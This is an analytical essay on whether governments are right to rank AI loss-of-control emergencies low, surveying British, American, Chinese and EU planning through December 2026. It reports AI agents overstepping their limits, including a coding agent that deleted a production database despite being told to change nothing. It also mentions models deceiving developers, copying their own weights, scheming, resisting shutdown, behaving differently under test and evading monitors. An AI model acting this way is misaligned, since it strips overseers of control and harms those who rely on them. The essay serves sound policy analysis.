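# Whether governments are right to give AI loss-of-control scenarios low priority in emergency planning

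## What loss of control means and how governments choose which emergencies to plan for

For several years governments have named loss of control over artificial intelligence as a possible danger, but they have written few plans for responding to it. Critics call this a failure of imagination. Defenders answer that governments cannot plan for every speculative scenario and must prepare for more likely disasters first. Judging between these views requires some understanding of what loss of control would involve and how governments rank emergencies.

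### What counts as loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "loss of control" to mean that one or more general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control, and that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. General-purpose systems can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots and software agents. Nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on the text, so this is about as close to an official definition as the subject has.

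The most important part of the 2026 definition is the cost of recovery. An older wording, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps, requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that this wording leaves it unclear whether an event counts if people could still regain control at enormous expense. Under the 2026 definition, it does. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its scheme for emergency planning on whether recovery is extremely costly or impossible. If recovery is extremely costly, responders need a plan for containing the system, removing the threat and rebuilding. A response plan is useless if recovery is impossible, so the only worthwhile spending is on making that outcome less likely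 beforehand.

Stix and colleagues drew a similar line using a different method. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, and kept the 12 that were detailed enough for an estimate of economic damage. They plotted these by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). They call a scenario a "deviation" if it causes less than about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from an American threshold for a national-level cyberattack. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control means maximal and permanent damage, such as human extinction, the outcome in four of the 12 scenarios.

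These borders are rough, as Stix and colleagues admit, and the two axes are less independent than they look because the team used the same economic estimate for both. The bounded category is also huge, ranging from a bad cyber incident to anything short of the end of humanity. Planners still need it because it includes the cases in which a response could change the outcome.

Much smaller episodes, called agent incidents, already happen. In these, an AI agent, meaning a system that acts through software tools as well as answering questions, takes consequential actions its operators did not intend. Stix and colleagues cite a coding system that wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Control was easy to regain, so this was not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it. It arguably was one under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose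 AI, which covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Officials using different definitions could therefore record the same incident as either a loss of control or a software accident.

A practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". This vagueness also causes a practical problem. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

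Human misuse is distinct from loss of control. When a criminal uses a model to write malware, the model is doing what somebody wants, so Bengio and colleagues treat malicious use in its own chapter. The two overlap in one case, when a person deliberately builds or instructs a system to escape control, out of malice or from a belief that AI ought to be free of human restraint. That begins as misuse and becomes loss of control once nobody, including the person who started it, can regain control of the system.

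Loss of control can also happen slowly. Bengio and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system undermines the people overseeing it, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they retain little meaningful oversight. Their chapter on loss of control covers the active kind, while the Singapore document's definition includes both.

### Naming a risk, studying it, preventing it and planning for it

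A government can take a danger seriously in several ways, and people who argue about preparedness often confuse them. The easiest is to name the danger publicly. A House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026 gives two British examples. In 2023 Britain signed the Bletchley declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control". In October 2025 the head of the Security Service, MI5, spoke publicly of autonomous AI systems that may evade human oversight, but added that he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios. Such statements draw attention to the danger but don't commit anyone to act when an emergency happens.

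Studying the risk means finding out whether and how loss of control could happen. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for behaviour that could lead to it, and the government commissioned the RAND study. Prevention means making loss of control less likely. One team at the institute designs procedures to stop a system from undermining its overseers, such as having people audit actions that an AI monitor has flagged as suspicious. Another team funds research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

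Officials write a contingency plan before an emergency to set out who will act if prevention fails, and with what powers and resources. The UK Government published a general framework for managing crises of any kind, the Amber Book, in April 2025. A plan for loss of control would also have to specify who confirms that the alarm is real, who may order a data centre to shut down and under what law, which engineers the government can call at any hour, and how hospitals keep working if the shutdown cuts off their computer services.

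The dispute over priorities is mainly about contingency plans. A government can have a good record on research and prevention and still have nobody assigned to order an emergency response. Gruetzemacher argues that the research literature is similarly lopsided, with almost all of it about alignment and prevention and very little about what to do once control of a system is lost. Good prevention does make a plan less likely to be needed, and some defenders of the present priorities would consider that reason enough.

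### How a risk register works

A risk register is a government's list of the emergencies it plans for, each scored for likelihood and impact. Britain is a convenient example because it publishes its list and much of the method behind it. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment. Its 95 entries consist of 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios.

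Each risk has an owner, usually a government department, which starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario. This is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes, and not a forecast of what will probably happen. Officials explained in an internal account of the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), that without a common standard one department might submit its best case and another its worst, and nobody could compare the two. Excluding extremes keeps the planning proportionate, but it also raises the question of whether the method suits risks that people worry about mainly because of their extremes.

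The owner then scores the scenario's likelihood and impact separately, each from 1 to 5. The bands below come from the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition*, and the likelihood bands are the same in the 2026 edition.

| Score | Chance of the scenario within the window | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
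| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | above 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

Assessors use indicators such as deaths and financial cost to measure seven kinds of harm, including disruption to essential services, damage to the environment and damage to international relations, and combine the results into one impact score. The likelihood and impact scales are both roughly logarithmic, and each step up in likelihood means an event is about five times as probable. The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because everything on the list is fairly unlikely. Outside experts challenge the scores, and each score has a confidence rating.

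For accidents and natural hazards, assessors use data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate how likely the scenario is to occur at least once in five years. For malicious risks such as terrorism, they use a two-year window because such threats change faster, and they weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. The length of the window can change a risk's likelihood score. If an event has a steady 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of at least one occurrence in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, which scores 4. Over two years it is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, which scores 3.

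Loss of control does not fit neatly into either method. It would usually involve no human attacker, which suggests the five-year window. But Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental cases, in which interacting systems escalate until no one can oversee them, from adversarial ones, in which an AI system adapts to whatever the responders try. Intent, capability and vulnerability describe the adversarial cases fairly well. AI also changes fast enough to justify the short window, if fast change is the reason for it.

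In the 2025 edition's pandemic scenario, for example, planners assume a respiratory disease that spreads without any successful countermeasure and makes half the population ill. About 4% of those with symptoms (some 1.34 million people) need hospital care, and 2.5% (up to 840,000) die. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) rates the pandemic's impact at 5 (catastrophic) and its likelihood at 4 (a 5–25% chance within five years), and almost no risk on the grid ranks higher.

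That example also shows that the scale doesn't distinguish between disasters above its top threshold. On deaths alone, a disaster that killed 1,100 people would get the same 5 as a pandemic that killed 840,000, and so would human extinction. The grid was built to sort the emergencies a country ordinarily faces.

### Acute risks, chronic risks and all-hazards planning

The register covers acute risks, which are discrete, time-bound events that need an emergency response, such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are continuous, long-term challenges that wear down the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change or antimicrobial resistance. British officials stopped listing chronic risks in the register after the 2020 edition and now assess them separately. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26.

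An acute risk gets a scenario, a place on the grid and a list of the capabilities responders would need. A chronic risk generally gets strategy and policy changes, although the owners of acute risks must now also show how chronic ones feed into theirs. British officials class the evolving impact of AI as chronic. That seems right for passive loss of control, the gradual surrender of decisions to machines. But a system that escapes its developer's oversight on a particular day and starts copying itself onto other computers looks like an acute event by the government's own definition.

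The British risk register is meant to cover a representative range of risks, rather than every risk, that can serve as a "cause-agnostic basis" for planning, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. This approach, called all-hazards planning, prepares for the consequences that many emergencies share, whatever their cause. A storm, a cyberattack or a misbehaving AI system could each black out a city, and in all three cases hospitals would need generators and fuel. The government therefore keeps general capabilities, including stockpiles and expert response teams, that it can send to an emergency nobody foresaw. The approach is weaker at dealing with the cause itself. A generator can keep hospital wards lit during a pandemic, but it can't help produce a vaccine, or find and isolate an AI system that has spread across data centres in several countries.

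### Three questions for any ranking

To decide where to spend its next pound, a government needs more than an event's position on the grid. It has to know how likely and how bad the event is, how much preparation would help, and what that preparation would displace.

A less likely emergency can have as many expected deaths as a more likely one if it is severe enough. At the bottom of the pandemic's likelihood band, a 5% chance of 840,000 deaths comes to 42,000 expected deaths over five years. An event with a 0.2% chance would have to kill 21 million people to match that. Bounded loss of control could kill more or fewer than 21 million, while extinction would kill far more, so the comparison depends heavily on how likely loss of control is. Experts do not agree on that probability. Bengio and colleagues report that some find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough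 to deserve attention because of its potential severity.

An event's severity is separate from its actionability, meaning how far preparing now would reduce the harm if the event happened. A terrible event that no plan could soften may deserve less of a planner's time than a moderate one whose harm an inexpensive plan would halve. Bengio and colleagues think that managing loss of control could take substantial preparation. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. If both are right, the value of a plan depends heavily on how early someone detects the loss of control.

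The last question is about opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of the same money, staff and attention. About 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding. A resilience team that spends a month on a loss-of-control exercise loses a month of flood planning or similar work, unless the exercise also leaves the team better prepared for floods.

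## What governments have planned for and left out, up to December 2026

By December 2026 the British government had warned publicly about loss of control, paid for research into it and begun building a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, but it had not published a plan for a loss-of-control emergency. The European Union and California had gone further in law, and China had put AI into its national emergency plan, but none appears to have published such a plan. Britain publishes more of its emergency planning than most countries, so its omissions are easier to see.

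### Britain up to July 2026

The British government started with research, launching what is now the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. That autumn the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also set up a Central AI Risk Function. According to the House of Lords Library, it works with the institute to reduce the likelihood and impact of AI risks, including loss of control.

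Legislation has moved much more slowly. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the new government repeated this in that year's King's Speech. Ministers had not published a bill by January 2026. A month earlier, Liz Kendall, the science secretary, had told MPs that she was considering specific areas where the government might need to act, rather than one all-encompassing law.

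In July 2025 the UK government published its survey of chronic risks, which covers slow-moving dangers and accompanies the risk register. The AI chapter covers biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, job losses, the design of bioweapons and data poisoning, in which someone slips harmful examples into the material a model learns from. The chapter warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures and lists the AI Security Institute among the mitigations, but it never mentions loss of control. Its longer-term uncertainties are how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race.

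In the same month, RAND published a study of loss-of-control emergencies that one part of government had commissioned, though another part had left such emergencies out of its survey of AI's risks. RAND's researchers recommended a shared definition with criteria for detection, escalation procedures at AI companies, protected channels for whistleblowers, and containment measures prepared in advance.

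MI5's public warning followed in October 2025. Sir Ken McCallum, its director general, said people would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking about what defending the country might require in the years ahead. He gave no details of any plan, though a public speech would not normally include them.

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, did not say yes or no in the Cabinet Office's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He replied that officials keep all the register's risks under review, and that the 2025 edition and the survey of chronic risks already dealt with AI as a chronic risk. He added that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

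That last detail means that officials had thought of loss of control and written it down more than four months before the next national register came out. But the two registers have different purposes. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report published in July, says the government uses its classified National Security Risk Assessment to plan for the most severe risks, such as floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and armed conflict. A scenario in one department's register does not necessarily lead to a plan of that kind. Jarvis did not say how the science department scores its scenarios, or whether anyone has written a response to them.

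### The July 2026 risk register

The new register came out on 14 July 2026, and it appears to have no entry for loss of control. The government added seven risks to this edition. The UK Government guide and the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the announcement that accompanied it, describe these between them:

- interference in democracy
- cyberattacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems
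- other disruption to data infrastructure
- digital resilience failure, a scenario that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

These are eight descriptions for seven entries, so two of the descriptions probably overlap. None describes a loss of control over AI. In the February question, the MP assumed that the 2025 edition had no such entry, and Jarvis did not correct that assumption.

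Officials did consider AI when they revised the register, and wrote in their guide that it can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and allow less skilled people to launch them. They treated AI as something that makes familiar emergencies more likely or more severe. This approach works well when a criminal uses a model to attack a water company, but less well when responders have to stop the AI system itself.

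Some of the new entries would still help in a loss-of-control emergency. If the authorities had to shut down a data centre to contain an AI system, hospitals and banks could use any plans they had made for a data infrastructure failure. Those plans would not help anyone find other copies of the system.

According to the progress report, the British government's central crisis team had supported responses over the previous year to heatwaves, three storms, two terrorist attacks, conflict in the Middle East, a meningitis outbreak in Kent and a hantavirus outbreak on a ship. None of these emergencies began with an AI system. The report's one paragraph on AI as a long-term challenge is about the economy, jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes.

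### Britain's autumn measures

The government's position changed after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all reported agent incidents during testing or development. On 7 September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, addressed the incidents in a written statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government "agentic AI incident response capability". This was the first publicly announced British money for responding to AI agents that act outside their instructions, rather than for studying them or making them safer.

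The £115 million comes from the Defence Investment Plan. Narayan did not say how it would be divided, how many people the new team would have or when the team would be ready. The team's purpose is also narrower than it may sound. A team that can clear a misbehaving agent from a company's network may not be able to stop a system that has copied itself to several countries and adapts to what responders do. Still, if loss of control begins as an ordinary-looking incident, this team would probably be the first to respond.

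In the statement, Narayan treated these incidents largely as a computer security problem. He told Parliament that existing security measures, together with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented them. Most of the other measures he listed are for cyber defence, including £210 million for the security and resilience of public services and £90 million for the wider economy. He also promised to consider whether existing cyber rules should include more on autonomous systems.

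On 12 October the British government explicitly named loss of control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that officials would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and related rules to protect essential services from emerging AI dangers, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight. The National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute had also begun working out how the country should respond to incidents involving AI agents. Officials warned that a major incident of this kind could move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are organised to handle, and that Britain would need new expertise and capabilities.

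This announcement is the closest the government has come to admitting that its general crisis arrangements are not enough. The work it describes had only just begun. In it, the government gives no deadline for a plan and does not say who would be in charge.

Incident reporting is another gap. Under the bill, data centres and essential services such as health, energy and water would have to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. But an AI system that escapes its developer's control may involve no attacker, and a company that catches it in time may see no reason to report it as an attack. In October the government said it would examine how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the firms affected.

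By the end of November the subject had reached the Prime Minister. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the AI Security Institute to publish the letter in which it had briefed him on the risks. He also proposed four international guardrails:

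- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it out of the hands of bad actors.

A Cabinet committee under the Prime Minister is a clear sign of political priority, and the November Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But the guardrails are mostly about prevention and disclosure. The power to "step in" is the closest to an emergency response, and Burnham did not say who would use it or how.

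Attention in Parliament has been uneven. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee published *Are we ready?* (2026), a long report on British resilience, two weeks before Burnham's announcement. The report has sections on risk assessment, supply chains, emergency exercises, volunteers and disinformation, but none on AI.

### The United States: AI as a cyber problem

The main American policy document is the AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. It deals with loss of control mostly through research, recommending that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on understanding how AI systems work, controlling them and making them harder to subvert. The plan also calls for federal experts to test frontier models for national security risks. Its leading examples of those risks are cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive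 weapons, and do not include loss of control.

The White House plan does have a section on responding to AI incidents, published more than a year before the British funding announcement. It recommended that standards bodies and industry include AI in the procedures and equipment of incident response teams, and that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revise its playbooks for cyber incidents to cover AI systems. The stated aim was to limit the damage to critical services if AI systems fail. That is sensible preparation for a hospital whose diagnostic system breaks down or a company whose model has been hacked, but responders to a loss of control would also need to know how to deal with a system that works very well and will not stop.

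American cyber planning has the same limitation. Under the National Cyber Incident Response Plan of 2016, the Justice Department leads the pursuit of whoever is responsible, the homeland security department helps the victims, and the intelligence agencies supply information about the threat. Much of this would be useful if an AI system escaped, but there might be nobody to arrest, and the victim might be the company that built the system and understands it best.

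Later federal work has concentrated on attackers too. CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, describes a national cyber strategy of March 2026 with six pillars, one of which is the protection of critical infrastructure. The analysis calls American measures fragmented and says the threats are rapidly outpacing them. The GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the congressional audit office, gives two recent examples of AI in cyberattacks, both of which involve misuse rather than loss of control. In one, an attacker set several AI agents to test malicious code against security products. In the other, an attacker with little skill used commercial AI services to help break into devices that had weak passwords.

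The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, published in March 2026 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives AI its own section. The assessment concentrates on the most direct threats, mainly over the following year. Such a short horizon works for dangers that are already visible but tends to leave out those that depend on what the next generation of models can do.

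Two developments later in 2026 could make a response easier to organise. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) covered an August proposal to treat the AI industry as critical infrastructure, with CISA as the lead agency. The proposal is meant to protect models and data centres from cyberattack, but it would also give CISA a standing relationship with the companies whose help it would need if a model got out of control. In November, *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA had given its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks, national preparedness and the agency's ability to respond. The guidance is general preparation for cyber and infrastructure emergencies, which an AI emergency might well resemble in its first hours.

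Congress has asked for something broader at least once, in a December 2022 law that required homeland security officials to assess catastrophic and existential risks and to add a strategy for protecting civilians to federal emergency plans. The assessment, written by RAND researchers and published in October 2024, covered AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes. The United States has therefore had a legal basis for planning against extreme AI risks for four years.

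Stix and colleagues point to two other American measures that bear on loss of control. The first is the AI Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI systems for dangers that include loss of control. Testing would improve the evidence and might give early warning, but it would not itself contain a system.

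The second is California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts as one when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

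California is unusual in sending these reports to an emergency agency, which already runs responses to fires and earthquakes. But the law mainly covers reporting and doesn't specify how the agency should contain a model. The injury threshold would also exclude many escapes that developers catch early, which are probably the cases planners could learn most from.

### China: an official scenario and a place in the emergency plan

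Chinese officials have described loss of control more vividly than most Western ones. In September 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that warned of AI systems acquiring outside resources by themselves, copying themselves, seeking power and trying to take control from humans. The second version, published in September 2025, kept loss of control as a concern and added a principle about preventing it. Both versions guide companies and regulators but are not legally binding.

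China revised its national emergency plan in February 2025 and included AI security among the risks it covers. Two months later, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. On paper, China has gone further than Britain, whose published risk register has no separate entry for an AI emergency.

What the entry means in practice is less clear. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, so "AI security" could refer to protecting people from an AI system or protecting the system from hackers. The national plan is also general, and Chinese authorities normally set out responses to particular kinds of emergency in more specialised plans. The entry shows that AI has a recognised place in Chinese emergency planning, but not that anyone has practised shutting down an escaped model.

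### The European Union: a duty to report

The European Union has addressed loss of control mostly through regulation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding under the EU's AI Act.

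One of those duties is to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2025, it has applied to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The code gives signatories two days to make a first report if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Cybersecurity breaches include a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make it up, out of its developer's systems. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. The European rules can therefore require a report of an escape before it hurts anyone, which California's rules often would not because of their injury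 threshold.

The Act also lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that poses a serious systemic risk. The legislation set August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. But a recall only works while the provider can still switch the model off. If copies are running on computers that the provider does not control, the Commission would need help from police forces, cloud companies and governments outside Europe. Emergency response in the EU also remains mainly a national responsibility, so each member state would still have to deal with its own failing hospitals or power supplies.

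### How far the charge of neglect holds

| | Official warnings | Research and testing | Law | Response planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Bletchley in 2023, MI5 in 2025, Prime Minister in 2026 | AI Security Institute since 2023 | No AI law; changes to a cyber bill under study | Agent incident team funded September 2026; no published plan for loss of control |
| United States | Mostly about cyberattacks and weapons | Federal model testing; control research recommended in 2025 | No federal duty to report loss of control; California requires some reports | AI added to cyber incident planning |
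| China | Loss-of-control scenario in 2024 and 2025 frameworks | Encouraged by official guidance | Frameworks not binding | AI security in the 2025 national emergency plan |
| European Union | One of four systemic risks in the 2025 code | Required of developers | Binding duty to report serious incidents | Power to order a recall; emergency response mainly national |

On this record, governments have paid attention to loss of control but neglected the response to it. Britain in particular has been studying it for three years, and its officials had written scenarios for it before the summer's incidents made it a political subject. A British official who learned that a model was copying itself across the internet could call experts at the AI Security Institute and use a general framework for running a crisis. But no published document specifies who decides that control has been lost, or who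 can order a private data centre to shut down.

Because the British register has no entry for AI loss of control, no department has to prepare a worst-case scenario for the public register or defend a score for it. The register informs the 38 Local Resilience Forums, the partnerships through which councils, emergency services and other local bodies prepare for emergencies. The forums now have a scenario for the failure of data infrastructure, but none for an AI system that keeps spreading while they try to restore services.

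Governments may have better plans in secret. The British guide acknowledges that the public register leaves out some highly sensitive areas. The Cabinet Office is also updating its classified crisis plans, known as the War Books, for the first time since 2004. In 2027 it will run the country's largest home defence exercise in decades, which will test the response to hybrid attacks in a scenario whose details are secret. Given what McCallum said in public, someone in the intelligence agencies has probably thought about an escaped AI system.

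But there are reasons to doubt that Britain has a mature secret plan. In October 2026 officials said they were still working out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and that doing so would take new expertise. A secret plan would also have limits, because much of the work would fall to cloud companies, AI developers, hospitals and foreign governments, which can't rehearse a plan they haven't seen.

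Britain's response planning could fairly be called neglected until about September 2026, and late and unfinished since then. The US federal government has prepared mainly for attackers and failing systems. The EU has built better systems for warning of an incident than for responding to one. Outsiders can't easily tell how much planning lies behind China's official language.

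## The case that the omission is a failure of imagination

Critics who accuse planners of a failure of imagination borrow the charge from the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chapter 11 of the commission's 2004 report describes failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. The commission had found several officials who did think of the danger, so it was not using "failure of imagination" in the usual sense, that nobody had thought of it.

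### What the 9/11 Commission found

In August 1999, intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among the operations Osama bin Laden's followers might attempt. They judged it unlikely, an "option of last resort", because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Planners at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which guards the continent's airspace, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea because it seemed unrealistic and would distract from the exercise's main subject, a war in Korea.

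Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, went further in 1998 with a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a Learjet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would have to ask the president for rules of engagement, and there was no mechanism for asking. The exercise ended without a clear answer, so officials knew of the problem three years before the September 11 attacks.

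The commissioners concluded that governments have to make imagination routine. American intelligence agencies had been refining methods against surprise attack since Pearl Harbor, and the commissioners boiled these down to four steps:

1. Think about how a surprise attack might be launched.
2. Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities.
3. Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible.
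4. Adopt defences against the most dangerous possibilities, or at least something that would give earlier warning.

The government's analysts had skipped all four steps for aircraft used as weapons. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never worked through such an attack from the attackers' side. The commissioners believed that if it had, it would soon have noticed that the plotters' hardest problem was finding someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet. That would have made flight training a sign worth watching. In August 2001 the authorities arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a Minnesota flight school, and top CIA officials received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". The briefing had no effect on the warning system, because nobody had set it up to look for student pilots. Nobody had examined the defences inside an aircraft either, such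 as the strength of cockpit doors.

The commissioners wrote that the methods had not failed but "were not really tried". On this view, a good guess is of little use until someone has the job of following it up. The American judge Richard Posner disagreed with much of the Commission's reasoning, but governments' critics need to make this version of the charge about AI.

### The four steps applied to loss of control

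By December 2026 the British government had thought about how people might lose control of an AI system, but it had left much of the work on warning signs to think tanks and AI companies and had only begun to build defences.

British officials did better at the thinking than the Counterterrorist Center did, since the science department had the scenarios that Jarvis mentioned to Parliament. But nobody outside government can tell whether officials have worked through a scenario from both sides, asking what the AI system would need and what responders would try.

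Somani and colleagues found no consensus in 2025 on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which signs would give the best warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February 2026 report from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, proposes seven indicators and five levels of warning. The indicators include scheming, in which a system covertly pursues its own goals while appearing to behave as intended, manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators, and deception that systematically gives people false beliefs. Engineers and executives would agree on a response to each level before the system reaches it. This proposal is very close to what the Commission had in mind, but it came from outside government.

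All three of those indicators describe how a system behaves. The flight school example suggests that indicators could also be chosen by what the threat cannot do without. An AI system that has left its developer's control still needs computers to run on, and somebody owns those computers and pays for the electricity. Unexplained use of rented computing power might therefore be a warning sign, as the hijackers' flying lessons were. Somani and colleagues did recommend that governments and companies share information about computing resources, though mainly to improve general awareness of the risk.

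Detecting incidents depends heavily on the companies that build the models, which test them before release and monitor them afterwards with limited outside checking, according to Somani and colleagues. Models may also behave differently under test, and people can modify an openly released model with little oversight. The AI Security Institute does its own testing. By February 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, had begun developing a prototype "Loss of Control Observatory" to detect real-world incidents, according to Longterm Wiki. But in October 2026 the British government was still working out how companies should report serious AI incidents. A cloud company that noticed something odd before then could easily have had the right fact but no reason to think it mattered, like the officials who read about Moussaoui.

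Defences came last. Ministers announced an incident team in September 2026, but until it is running and somebody has settled what it may order a company to do, Britain is roughly where Clarke was after his Learjet exercise, with some capable people and an unanswered question about authority.

### The think tanks' case that governments are unprepared

Several think tanks had raised that question of authority well before the summer of 2026. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a report on Britain's readiness for AI emergencies in September 2025. Whittaker writes in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary of the report, that its central finding was that the government lacks the powers to intervene in a crisis and relies on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which the centre called "imperfect and fragile". The centre wanted an AI bill to let ministers demand information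 from the companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model during an emergency.

The claim about powers may be a little too strong. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations for the most serious emergencies, and they might try to use these against an AI company. But they chose other laws for Covid-19, and it is unclear whether the Act would let them switch off a model, a question better settled before an emergency. TIME reported that the centre was also concerned about disasters that people cause with AI's help, such as terrorist attacks. Its argument for new powers therefore doesn't depend on loss of control being likely, which strengthens the case for the powers but makes the report weaker evidence that officials have neglected loss of control in particular.

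The centre modelled its framework on Britain's approach to biological security. The framework has four aims: to anticipate threats, prevent them, rehearse a response that includes the leading AI companies, and have the legal power to act fast. The centre also called for a national AI security strategy like the one for biology. But a strategy does not guarantee preparation. Only one of the 48 pages in Britain's 2018 Biological Security Strategy was about implementation, and an expert witness later told a parliamentary committee that officials had implemented very little of the strategy by the time Covid-19 arrived.

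RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. The players took the part of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises an American president in a crisis, and had to recommend a government response. They wanted a detailed response plan that had been written before the crisis. People who have just spent hours inside a fictional emergency will nearly always wish they had prepared for it, and a similar exercise about a solar storm would probably produce the same request. Still, the request shows that general experience of crises did not make the players feel they could do without a plan.

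Chorev and Predd (2025) also argue, in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, that leaders rarely get to choose their priorities. George W. Bush came to office hoping to reduce America's commitments abroad, and the September 11 attacks reversed that. Barack Obama was trying to pull the country out of the Middle East when the Arab revolutions drew him back in. On this view, ranking AI low today would not spare leaders an AI crisis, and they would have thought less about how to handle it. The same is true of every danger a government ranks low, however, so the argument needs a further reason for choosing AI over the rest.

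Critics cite recent experiments as a reason to plan for loss of control. Somani and colleagues pointed to early signs of deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication in advanced models, and Gruetzemacher cites AI systems' deception and resistance to being shut down as reasons to treat the matter as urgent. Critics also argue that emergency preparation would complement the testing and safety standards that governments already support, and that states have long prepared for other sudden threats, such as terrorism.

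### Whether the register's rules shut out new dangers

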